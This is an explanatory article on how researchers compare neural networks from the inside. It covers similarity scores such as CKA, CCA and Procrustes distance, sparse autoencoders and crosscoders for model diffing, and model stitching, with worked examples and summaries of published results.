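# Comparing neural networks' internal representations beyond single-number scores: model stitching, sparse crosscoders and related methods

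## What is compared when two networks are compared from the inside?

Researchers usually compare neural networks by scoring their outputs on the same test. They can also run both networks on the same inputs and compare the numbers that each one computes on the way to its answer. Many methods reduce these internal numbers to a single similarity score, but others give a more detailed result. For example, model stitching produces a map from one network's internal numbers to the other's, and a sparse crosscoder produces a dictionary of concepts in which each concept has a separate entry for each network.

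Comparing networks from the inside can reveal differences that tests miss. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, point out that two networks with similar outputs may still have dissimilar internal representations. This also matters for safety, because developers can only test an updated language model for problems that somebody has already thought of. *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a post by Claude's developer, Anthropic, presents internal comparison as a way to find problems that nobody has anticipated.

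### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A network is a chain of functions called layers, each of which takes in a vector (a list of numbers) and outputs another. The vector a layer outputs for a given input is the *activation* at that layer, and each number in it belongs to one unit, or neuron. Stacking the activations for N inputs gives a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron, which Klabunde and colleagues call the layer's *representation*. Most comparisons start from two such matrices computed on the same inputs.

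Language models need a little more vocabulary. Nearly all of them are transformers, networks that read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector for each token. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the running vector after layer ℓ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ stands for the token itself, $\text{Attn}_k$ is what layer k adds after gathering information from other positions in the text, and $\text{MLP}_k$ is what a small network inside layer k adds after processing each position alone. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) No component overwrites the sum. Each one reads from it and adds to it, and the sum is therefore a shared channel between all the components. Its name is the *residual stream*, and many comparisons of language models take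 their activations from it.

The model uses the last vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. *Diff Mining* (2026), a paper on comparing a model's predictions before and after further training, defines a language model as a map from a text to a probability distribution over the next token. Training starts from random weights and lowers the average *next-token loss* over a very large body of text. This loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6.

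*Fine-tuning* is further training of a trained network on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as conversations with a helpful assistant. The network before this step is the *base model* and the network after it is the *fine-tuned model*. Barez and colleagues note that many of the behaviours that worry safety researchers, such as flattering the user, arise during fine-tuning.

### Why the coordinates do not line up

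Neuron 17 in one network usually does not do the same job as neuron 17 in another, even when the two networks have the same design and training data and differ only in their random initial weights.

In a layer with just two coordinates, network A might respond to French text with the activation (2, 0). Network B has learned the same things, but its activation space is rotated by a quarter turn, so its activation for the same text is (0, 2). Anyone who compares only the first coordinates will wrongly conclude that only A detects French. The rotation need not affect B's output, because the next layer can undo it. If that layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W in A, then in B it receives hQ, where Q is the rotation matrix, and the weights QᵀW give the same result: (hQ)(QᵀW) = hW. The loss is the same for both networks, so minimizing it during training does not favor A's axes over B's.

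This freedom differs between parts of a transformer. Within an MLP block, a nonlinear function such as ReLU (which sets negative numbers to zero) acts on each coordinate separately, so a rotation would change what it does but reordering the neurons would not. Barez and colleagues say that such a space has a *privileged basis*, whereas no operation in the residual stream singles out the axes.

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers of the same design from different random starting weights. Their accuracies were almost equal, between 58.65% and 58.84%. The researchers then paired each unit in one network with the unit in another that correlated with it best. In the first layer, the best pairs correlated at close to 1 and the worst at about 0.3, so some units had near-perfect counterparts and others had no close match. Groups of units in different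 networks often covered the same subspace with different axes. The researchers suggest that one network might use six units to represent human faces where another uses five. A strict one-to-one pairing would then give the sixth unit an unrelated partner, even though neither network lacks anything the other represents.

Single neurons in language models match even less often. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) used 100 million tokens of text to compare five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points (seeds). They found that only 1–5% of neurons consistently fire on the same inputs across models. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that this share grows during training, but only from under 5% to nearly 6%.

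The axes are not completely arbitrary, though. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched units between a small reference model and other language models on 627 sentences, then rotated the coordinates at random and matched again. The average correlation on held-out sentences fell only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.25, but it fell in all 12 pairs of models. One possible cause is Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts each coordinate separately. For comparing two networks, the low correlation itself may matter more than the drop, since matching coordinates one by one recovers little with or without the rotation.

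Rotation doesn't account for every difference either. In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) compared the subspaces that groups of neurons span, which stay the same when the axes within a group change. They still found that the same layers of differently initialised networks were less similar than commonly expected.

### Features and superposition

If single coordinates are the wrong unit, directions are the obvious alternative. A *feature*, in the sense most of this literature uses, is a direction in activation space that stands for one concept. In A the direction (1, 0) stands for French and in B the direction (0, 1) does. On the strong version of this view, an activation is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions,

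$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is the direction of feature i and $\alpha_i$ its strength on the current input. Barez and colleagues treat this as an approximation that holds in some settings, since there are well-documented counterexamples.

A space with D dimensions has at most D mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably has to represent far more concepts than that. The *superposition* hypothesis is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. This causes interference, meaning that a readout along one direction also picks up some of its neighbours. The resulting error can be small if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses the smallest case, two features in a single dimension,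 where one can be stored as positive numbers and the other as negative ones. As the features become rarer, a ReLU decoder recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

Superposition is one possible explanation for why so many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Shi and colleagues point out that perpendicular features also produce such neurons if their directions are rotated away from the neuron axes, so such neurons alone don't prove that a network holds more features than dimensions.

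### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Nobody hands researchers a list of the features in a trained network. The usual tool for estimating one is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network trained on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list of feature activations f, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds h as a sum of learned directions:

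$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat h = W_{dec}f + b_{dec}$$

Training minimises the *reconstruction error* plus a *sparsity penalty*:

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The number λ sets the penalty per unit of feature activation. Researchers usually fix the length of every decoder direction at 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the directions to compensate.

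Suppose network A represents three features in two coordinates, with directions 120 degrees apart: French at (1, 0), computer code at (−0.5, 0.87) and food at (−0.5, −0.87). Let the encoder use the same three directions, with all the b terms at zero.

- A French text arrives as (2, 0). Its products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU removes the negatives, leaving f = (2, 0, 0), and the decoder rebuilds (2, 0) exactly. But f = (3, 1, 1) would rebuild it exactly too, because the three directions add up to zero. Only the penalty separates the two answers: 2λ against 5λ.
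- A French comment inside a piece of code, with both features at strength 1, arrives as (0.5, 0.87). The encoder returns (0.5, 0.5, 0). It has found the right two features, but at half their strength, and the squared error is 0.25. This is interference at work.

A real SAE may have thousands or millions of unlabeled features. Researchers guess the concept behind each one from the texts that activate it most.

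There are good reasons to doubt that the resulting dictionary is the only correct list of a network's features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that when an SAE is retrained from another seed, 91.8% of the features have a match with a dictionary size of 512, but only 54.5% do with a size of 32,768. Shi and colleagues also cite work in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

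A dictionary is also specific to the activation space it was trained on. Given B's activation for the French text, (0, 2), A's encoder outputs (0, 1.73, 0), which strongly indicates code and doesn't indicate French at all. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports the same effect in nine separately trained copies of a small language model, Pythia-70m. An SAE from one copy reconstructed another copy's activations less accurately than a constant average would have, and a single fitted rotation restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its stronger claim, that the rotation is essentially uniformly random, is hard to reconcile with the small preference for native axes that de Varda and colleagues measured, and with McCann's own finding that the copies' decoder directions already match closely without any rotation. The weaker claim, that dictionaries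 don't transfer between separately trained networks without some alignment, doesn't depend on how random the rotation is.

### Steering and patching

A direction that correlates with a concept may have no effect on the network's behaviour, so researchers test for an effect by changing activations while the model runs. *Steering* means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations and observing how the model's behaviour changes. If adding the "refusal" direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, the direction has some causal influence on refusal, although the experiment doesn't show the whole mechanism. *Patching* means replacing activations with others, for instance from a run on a different input or from another model, and measuring the effect on the output.

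### Wholes, features and changes

People compare two networks to answer different questions. Some want to know how similar two representations are overall. Those of A and B are identical up to a rotation, since any two inputs are equally far apart in both. Others want to know which features the networks share, and an overall similarity score can miss a difference there. If B lacked the food feature and the test inputs rarely mentioned food, the score would hardly change. Still others compare a base model with its fine-tuned version to learn what the fine-tuning changed.

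This last case is easier in one respect, because the fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights. Its coordinates therefore begin aligned with the base model's, and subtracting one model's activations from the other's makes sense. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding by Kissane and colleagues that SAEs trained on a base model largely keep working on its fine-tuned variants. The alignment isn't guaranteed, since feature directions can rotate during fine-tuning.

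Searching for what differs inside two models is called *model diffing*. As far as Lindsey and colleagues know, OpenAI's Clarity Team, whose members included Chris Olah, first set out the problem in 2018. GreaterWrong's forum topic page *Model diffing* traces the phrase to a post on Olah's views about AI safety. In programming, a "diff" tool lists the lines that differ between two versions of a file. In Anthropic's example, a reviewer using such a tool checks the 50 lines that changed and skips the other million.

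Comparing two networks is only partly like running a line-by-line diff on software, because fine-tuning can change most of a network's weights by small amounts. A list of the changed weights would then be about as long as a list of all the weights. A readable diff needs larger units, such as features, which come from an autoencoder or a similar tool that introduces its own errors.

### One number or many parts

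A *scalar measure* is a comparison whose result is one number. Klabunde and colleagues define a representational similarity measure as a function that takes two representation matrices and returns a real number. A common example is linear CKA, a score from 0 to 1 for how much two representations agree on which inputs are similar.

A *structured output* has parts that a researcher can inspect or test separately. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that covers several models at once, with 1 million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups: shared, specific to the base model, and specific to the fine-tuned model. Each model-specific group had between four and five thousand features. Researchers can look at the texts that activate any one feature or test it with a steering experiment, neither of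 which is possible with a single similarity score such as 0.9. But Lindsey and colleagues call these results very preliminary, and they couldn't immediately make sense of most of the model-specific features.

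## What do similarity scores measure, and what do they discard?

Separately trained networks rarely share axes, so researchers mostly agree that rotating one network's activation space should not change a useful similarity score. They disagree about what else a score should ignore, and that choice determines which differences between two networks can affect the result.

### Three scores and what each one ignores

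*Linear CKA* (centred kernel alignment) compares which inputs lie close together in each network. Let X and Y be two representations with one row per input, after subtracting each column's mean. The product XXᵀ is a table with the dot product of every pair of inputs in the first network, and YYᵀ is the same table for the second. The tables have the same size even if one network is much wider than the other, and rotating a network's activations doesn't change its table. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, each read as one long vector. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing networks and showed that it simplifies to

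$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{T}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{T}X\|_F\,\|Y^{T}Y\|_F}$$

where the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A score of 1 means that the two tables are proportional. A score of 0 means that no neuron in one network correlates with any neuron in the other.

*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) is an older method. It finds the weighted combination of X's neurons and the weighted combination of Y's neurons that correlate most strongly with each other. It then finds the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the narrower network has no dimensions left. The usual score is the mean of these correlations,

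$$\bar\rho = \frac{1}{p_1}\sum_{i=1}^{p_1}\rho_i$$

where $p_1$ is the smaller of the two widths. The weights can undo any stretching or shearing of the activation space, so CCA ignores every invertible linear map, and rotations are only a special case. The argument for this is the one that applied to rotations earlier: the next layer of the network could undo such a map too.

Kornblith and colleagues raise two objections to similarity scores that are unchanged by any invertible linear map. First, if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, such a map can generally turn any set of activations into any other. They prove that these scores then give the same value to every full-rank representation, however different the networks are. Second, the amount of variance along a direction carries information. Networks trained from different seeds tend to agree on their high-variance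 directions, but these scores treat a match there the same as a match in the lowest-variance directions.

Two variants of CCA are meant to fix this. SVCCA keeps only the highest-variance directions, usually enough to explain 99% of the variance, and runs CCA on those. PWCCA keeps all the directions but gives more weight to correlations that account for more of the first network's activations.

*Orthogonal Procrustes distance* rotates one representation as close as possible to the other and measures the gap that remains. In the notation of Klabunde and colleagues, adapted to X and Y, it is

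$$d(X,Y) = \min_{Q}\|XQ - Y\|_F = \left(\|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\|X^{T}Y\|_*\right)^{1/2}$$

where Q ranges over rotations and reflections and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The second form also works for networks of different widths. The distance depends on the overall scale of the activations, so researchers often rescale both matrices to length 1 first, which puts the squared distance between 0 and 2.

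A similarity score should ignore rotations only where the axes have no fixed meaning. In a classifier's output, each axis stands for a particular class. Klabunde and colleagues note that a score that ignores neuron order would treat two classifiers as equivalent even if they were fully confident in different classes. For example, it would not distinguish a network that labels every cat and dog correctly from one that swaps the two labels.

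### Adding one direction to a hundred

A small example shows how much a real difference can move each score. Suppose that representation X consists of 100 uncorrelated, centred directions, each with variance 1, and that Y is X plus one more uncorrelated direction of variance 1. With n inputs, XᵀX is n times the identity matrix, so its norm is 10n. The norm of YᵀY is √101·n, and YᵀX has 100 entries equal to n and zeros elsewhere. Therefore

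$$\text{CKA} = \frac{100n^2}{10n\cdot\sqrt{101}\,n} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1.01}} \approx 0.995$$

The score would be 0.995 whether the new direction represented French text or a user who is lying, because the calculation doesn't depend on what the direction means.

Suppose instead that the new direction is 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Its variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, and CKA falls short of 1 by about 5 parts in 10 million. A single new sparse feature would look more like this, although it may be much stronger than 1 when it appears. It would need a strength of about 10 to have variance 1 and bring CKA back down to 0.995.

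| Score | Ignores rotation | Ignores uniform rescaling | Ignores every invertible linear map | Extra direction, variance 1 | Extra direction, active on 1% of inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | no | 0.995 | 0.9999995 |
| Mean CCA | yes | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Squared Procrustes distance (0 = identical) | yes | only after rescaling to length 1 | no | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

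Mean CCA doesn't change, because every direction in X correlates perfectly with some direction in Y, and the average covers only as many directions as the narrower representation has. SVCCA would normally drop the rare direction before making the comparison.

CKA moves so little because of how it weights directions. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, write it as

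$$\text{CKA} = \sum_{i}\sum_{a}\frac{\lambda_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}}\,\frac{\mu_a}{\sqrt{\sum_b\mu_b^2}}\,M_{ia}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_a$ measure the variance along the two networks' principal directions (the directions in which their activations vary most, in descending order), and $M_{ia}$ is the overlap between direction i in one network and direction a in the other. CCA adds up the same overlaps with equal weights, whereas CKA weights them by variance, so a few strong directions can determine its score. If the extra direction has a small variance v, CKA drops by about v²/200, while the squared Procrustes distance grows by about v/100. For the rare direction, the Procrustes change is roughly 200 times larger than the CKA change, but still tiny.

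### Different changes, one score

Deleting one of X's 100 directions instead of adding one also gives a CKA of 0.995, as does doubling the variance of one direction. Someone who knows only the score can't tell whether the second network has gained a direction, lost one or amplified one it already had.

Any continuous similarity score must give many different representations the same value, because it reduces many numbers to one. With 200 inputs and 8,192 neurons, a single representation contains more than 1.6 million numbers. A discontinuous function could keep them all, for example by interleaving their digits into one long decimal, but the result would be a copy of the data and would not measure how similar two networks are. Some of the merging is deliberate, since a score should be the same for rotated copies of a representation. The rest depends on the formula, and a user may not want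 it.

*The Geometry of Updates* (2026) shows formally that CKA alone cannot determine Fisher alignment, a measure of whether two tasks call for similar changes to a model's weights. The paper constructs two tasks with identical representations, so their CKA is 1, but their Fisher alignment at the output layer is 0. A task compared with itself has the same CKA and a Fisher alignment of 1.

Networks that compute the same function can also get a low score. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves that such networks need not score 1 on representational similarity analysis (RSA), a close relative of CKA that correlates the two networks' tables of similarities between inputs. In the proof, one network has a single copy of a neuron, and RSA converges to a value below 1 as the other network gains more copies of it. Linear CKA can fall almost to zero when each network duplicates a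 different neuron. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated neurons of equal variance. Network A has M copies of the first and one of the second, while network B has one copy of the first and M of the second. If each network divides a neuron's outgoing weights equally among its copies, both compute the same output. Their CKA is 2M/(M² + 1), which is 1 for a single copy, 0.20 for ten and 0.02 for a hundred.

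Unused activity can have a similar effect. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives an upper bound on CKA of about √(k/P) when one of two otherwise identical representations also carries strong random noise in many extra dimensions. Here k is the number of dimensions in the noise-free representation and P is the number of data points. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 points, the bound is about 0.1.

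Despite these constructions, Yamins and Nayebi's main theorems support the case for convergence. The theorems cover networks that have no redundant neurons and solve a sufficiently hard task. If two such networks match up to a linear map and a shift at two adjacent layers, then the individual neurons that the task uses must also match. Counting each distinct neuron once, however many copies it has, then gives a perfect similarity score. But large language models are probably far from these conditions, given that only 1–5% of neurons matched across the GPT-2 models described earlier. Yamins and Nayebi also say that residual or attention components can add further symmetries, which can break an assumption they need to show that a function has only one minimal network. For a language model, a low raw score may therefore still reflect redundancy.

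### Testing the scores

Nobody knows the true similarity of two trained networks, so researchers test similarity scores on cases where they have an independent reason to expect a particular result. For example, Klabunde and colleagues point out that when two models' outputs differ and the final classification layer doesn't account for the difference, their representations must differ at some layer.

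In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) required that a similarity score change little when two networks differ only in their random seed, and a lot when a representation loses information that matters. They used a 12-layer version of BERT, an early transformer language model.

PWCCA failed the first requirement. It measured a greater distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models with different seeds than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. CKA did better and could distinguish the second model's seventh layer from layers 4 and 10 of the first.

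To test the second requirement, they deleted principal directions from BERT's last layer, starting with the weakest, and trained a simple classifier on what remained to judge whether a film review was positive. They counted a deletion as detectable once it shifted the score by more than switching random seeds did. CKA crossed this threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the directions, by which point the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). Procrustes distance crossed it at about 85% deleted (70% accuracy) and PWCCA at about 55% (75% accuracy). CKA missed the earlier deletions because it gives the strongest directions the most weight, which also explains its tiny drop in the worked example.

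A harder test used 100 copies of BERT, fine-tuned from the same pretrained model with different seeds. They performed about equally well on ordinary data, but their accuracy on a set of trick questions ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Ding and colleagues computed the scores on ordinary inputs only and compared them with the gaps in accuracy on the trick questions. The rank correlations were 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA. This is decent evidence that scores computed on ordinary inputs can reflect differences in behaviour that don't show up on those inputs. The result didn't generalise very well to two other stress tests, in which the models varied in both their pretraining and fine-tuning seeds and no score's correlation exceeded 0.25.

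In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader comparison, with 24 measures, six tests, 14 architectures and seven datasets from language, vision and graphs. No measure was best throughout. CKA ranked first in language, eighth in vision and eleventh in graphs. Procrustes distance was consistently in the top half.

One ReSi test, especially relevant to comparing features, checks whether a measure can separate models that have learned to rely on artificial shortcuts to different degrees. The researchers planted these shortcuts in the training data, where they gave away the right answer with varying reliability. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation, CKA scored 1.00 for the image classifier ResNet18 but 0.38 for BERT, where the best measures reached 0.64.

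Preprocessing matters too. Two versions of Procrustes distance differ only in whether they first rescale the matrices to norm 1. When the task was to separate BERT models trained on different proportions of random labels, the version with rescaling scored 0.49 and the version without it scored 0.86. So a paper that reports "Procrustes distance" without describing the preprocessing omits a detail that can change the conclusion.

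### Too few inputs

CKA can also be high for reasons that have nothing to do with what the networks learned. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a CKA of 0.976 between pairs of unrelated random representations with 200 inputs and 8,192 dimensions.

Random vectors in a space with that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In each table of dot products, the diagonal entries (each input with itself) are therefore close to 8,192, while the others are small and scattered around zero. The two tables look alike only because both have a large diagonal. For random vectors with d dimensions and n inputs, CKA is roughly d/(d + n), which here is 8,192/8,392 = 0.976. The score would fall to 0.01 only with about 100 times as many inputs as dimensions.

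Setting the diagonals to zero and using an unbiased estimator for the remaining entries corrects this. The resulting score, *debiased CKA*, is 0.001 for the same random representations. Studies commonly use about 200 inputs, so an uncorrected CKA from a wide language model may be inflated.

The bias is usually milder for real networks, whose activations concentrate in fewer directions than random vectors do. Tang and colleagues tested 14 language models from seven families and found that the correction lowered the average score between families from 0.718 to 0.646. The seven pretrained base models, none derived from another, still scored between 0.61 and 0.80 with one another after correction. One base model scored higher with a separately trained model (0.685) than with its own fine-tuned version (0.674). A high score is therefore weak evidence that one model derives from another, although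 some methods for detecting stolen models had used it as such evidence.

Having too few neurons biases the scores in the opposite direction. Neuroscientists comparing a network with a brain can record only a small sample of the brain's neurons, and Kang and colleagues show that this systematically lowers both CKA and CCA.

### Similar representations, different answers

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, asked whether language models with similar representations also reason similarly. They gave 14 models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions, and computed CKA for all 91 pairs of models. Average CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. Pairs that gave different answers had a higher CKA (0.951) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.906).

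Usama and Chang also split each model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA averaged 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. They conclude that the models encode problems similarly but don't share a way of solving them.

The evidence that models are more similar on harder problems is mixed. Similarity was clearly higher on hard problems in science and misconceptions, but the gap was negligible in common sense (0.007) and reversed in mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang report no correction for sample size, although they had only about 200 problems in each of the two groups. The gap they found, 0.067, is about as large as the shift the correction made to average scores in Tang and colleagues' comparison (0.04 to 0.07). However, similarity was also higher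 on hard problems under a second measure, based on which problems are nearest neighbours in each model.

The two papers also disagree about untrained networks. Usama and Chang report that models with random weights were more similar to one another (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), and infer that training makes models less similar. Tang and colleagues found the opposite after correcting for bias, with average scores of 0.46 for untrained models and 0.69 for trained ones. The correction may account for the disagreement, but the studies also differ in their models and inputs. Usama and Chang's claim about training looks doubtful until someone repeats their study with debiased CKA. The gap between 0.875 and 0.274 is much harder to attribute to bias.

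### What the scores are good for

Scores are easier to compute and faster to read than richer comparisons. CKA needs no training, only a few matrix products, so it can compare many pairs. Usama and Chang's study took about 30 hours on a GPU. A richer comparison that returned thousands of features for each of 91 pairs would take a long time to read.

A single number per pair of representations is also the right kind of data for studying how similarity varies across many networks. Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to match corresponding layers in networks trained from different seeds, where CCA failed. They also found that wider networks learn more similar representations, and that networks trained on different datasets resemble one another in early layers but not in later ones.

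Similarity scores can also be used in ordinary statistical tests. Usama and Chang shuffled the data 10,000 times and found that a gap as large as theirs arose by chance less than 0.1% of the time. Ding and colleagues resampled their 100 fine-tuned models 2,000 times to put confidence intervals on the correlations, and showed that the ranking of PWCCA above Procrustes above CKA in that test was unlikely to be due to chance. But a small p-value doesn't show what caused the difference or rule out a bias that affects every sample.

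For language models, the ReSi results favour CKA or a related measure, distance correlation. Given the rest of the evidence, it seems sensible to use debiased CKA and also compute Procrustes distance, since the two weight weak directions differently.

### Heat maps of layers

Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and show the similarity scores as a heatmap. Two 12-layer networks give 144 scores. The heatmap has more structure than a single score because it shows at which layers similarity drops.

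*Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (2026) uses CKA between the layers of a single network to find groups of layers that behave alike and the points where the network's role changes. CKA locates these points only approximately. In VGG11, an image classifier, the paper's own metrics placed the change at layers 5 and 6, where CKA was low, but CKA was lowest at layer 4. The paper attributes this difference to the change happening gradually over several layers.

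A block of high values also doesn't show that the later layers in the block do no work. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) cautions that high CKA between layers shows only that they preserve a similar geometry, not that one layer passes on another's activations unchanged. As in the worked example above, a layer could add a rare new feature to everything it receives, and its cell in the grid would still read 1.000.

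A dark cell in a heatmap of similarity scores shows which layers to examine, but not which inputs or features are responsible. The last step of the calculation discards some of that detail. CCA finds pairs of matching directions and then averages their correlations. Procrustes distance uses a rotation Q to bring one network's activations closer to the other's, but the score keeps only the size of the remaining mismatch. Model stitching keeps such a map and tests it inside a running network.

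## What does model stitching output?

Model stitching joins the early layers of one trained network, the *sender*, to the late layers of another, the *receiver*, and measures how well the hybrid works. A small trained map between the two, the *stitch*, converts the sender's activations into a form the receiver can use.

### Building a stitched network

A researcher picks a layer ℓ in the sender A and a layer m in the receiver B, then freezes both networks so that their weights can't change. For an input x, the stitched network computes

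$$B_{>m}\big(T(A_{\le \ell}(x))\big)$$

where $A_{\le \ell}$ is the sender up to layer ℓ, T is the stitch and $B_{>m}$ is the receiver after layer m. The receiver's own early layers play no part. T is usually a single matrix, often with a constant vector added, which makes the map *affine*. In an image classifier the same matrix acts at every position in the image, and in a language model it acts on every token.

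There are two ways to train T. *Direct matching* brings the mapped activations as close as possible to the ones the receiver would have computed itself:

$$\min_T \sum_x \big\|T(A_{\le \ell}(x)) - B_{\le m}(x)\big\|^2$$

This needs no labels, and it has an exact solution when T is a matrix. If X and Y are the two representations, the best matrix is X⁺Y, where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X (a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix). If T may only rotate or reflect, the best matrix is the Q in the Procrustes distance, so computing that distance also produces a stitch that can be tested.

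*Task-loss training* instead minimises the error in the stitched network's final output:

$$\min_T \sum_x \mathcal{L}\big(B_{>m}(T(A_{\le \ell}(x))),\, y\big)$$

Here y is the correct answer and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. This takes more compute, because every training step has to run forward and backward through the receiver's late layers.

In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) tried both task-loss training and direct matching on pairs of image classifiers trained from different seeds. Task-loss training gave nearly perfect results on ResNet-20, where even the worst stitch, after the first convolutional layer, kept 80% of the receiver's accuracy. Direct matching did fairly well at many layers, but accuracy collapsed at several others.

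The most stable method was to start from the direct-matching solution and then train with the task loss. Direct matching had already brought the mapped activations as close as possible to the receiver's own, so this training moved them away, but it improved the stitched network's predictions.

Direct matching penalizes errors of a given size equally in every direction, whether or not the receiver uses that direction. Suppose the receiver's activations have variance 100 along a direction its late layers don't use and variance 1 along a direction they depend on. If T can carry only one direction, direct matching will keep the unused one. Csiszárik and colleagues tested a realistic version of this case by restricting T to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions, and the task-loss maps performed better than direct-matching maps of the same size.

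### Results on image classifiers

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced stitching layers and called the hybrids "Franken-CNNs" (a CNN is a convolutional neural network). Their receiver was AlexNet, a classifier with five convolutional layers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. They used three senders, trained on ImageNet, on a dataset of scenes called Places, and on a mixture of the two. AlexNet alone misclassifies 43% of the test images. With task-loss stitches, the hybrids had the following error rates:

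| Last layer from the sender | ImageNet sender | Places sender | Mixed sender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| 3 | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| 4 | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| 5 | 50% | 65% | 52% |

The first layers were interchangeable even when the sender had not been trained on ImageNet. At the fifth layer, using the sender trained on Places raised the error by 22 percentage points, which Lenc and Vedaldi attribute to later layers being more specific to their task. When AlexNet received the sender's activations without a stitching layer, the error was over 99%.

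That failure depends on the networks having been trained separately. *Represented but misread* (2026) joined the lower layers of base language models to the upper layers of their fine-tuned versions, and vice versa, with no map in between. Every hybrid wrote fluent text, as would be expected of models that share starting weights.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed stitching into a general method for comparing networks. They defined the *stitching penalty* as

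$$\min_{T}\ \mathcal{L}\big(B_{>m}\circ T\circ A_{\le \ell}\big) - \mathcal{L}(B)$$

where T ranges over a chosen family of simple maps. A penalty of zero means that the sender's early layers serve the receiver as well as its own do, and a negative penalty means that they serve it better.

The family of stitches has to be simple because a powerful stitch could learn the task by itself. To check for this, Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained network with random weights into a trained one. The penalty was high at late layers, so the stitch wasn't learning the task by itself there. The penalty was low at early layers, so a low penalty there is weak evidence that two networks have learned the same thing. They also tried keeping the random early layers and retraining everything above them, but this could not reliably distinguish a random network from a trained one because the retrained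 layers were too flexible.

With the method in place, they ran several comparisons:

- Different seeds. They trained two networks of each of six designs on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. Stitching at any layer raised the error by at most about 3 percentage points.
- Different training methods. On ImageNet, they stitched networks that had learned their features without labels into one trained with labels. The penalty stayed within about 5 points. In a smaller version on CIFAR-10 it stayed within 3 points, while CKA between the same networks ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer.
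- Worse labels. The early half of a network trained only to separate animals from objects worked about as well as the receiver's own early half. So did the early half of a network trained with 50% random labels, but not of one trained with 100% random labels.
- More data. A receiver trained on 10,000 images improved when its early layers came from a network trained on 25,000.
- Longer training and greater width. Layers from longer-trained or wider networks also improved the receiver, but layers from narrow networks did not improve wide ones.

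Bansal and colleagues call two networks *stitching-connected* if they can be stitched at every layer with a low penalty. They conjecture that standard training almost always produces stitching-connected networks when the architecture and data distribution are the same. Their evidence comes entirely from image classifiers. Researchers also disagree about whether a low penalty shows that two networks represent the same things.

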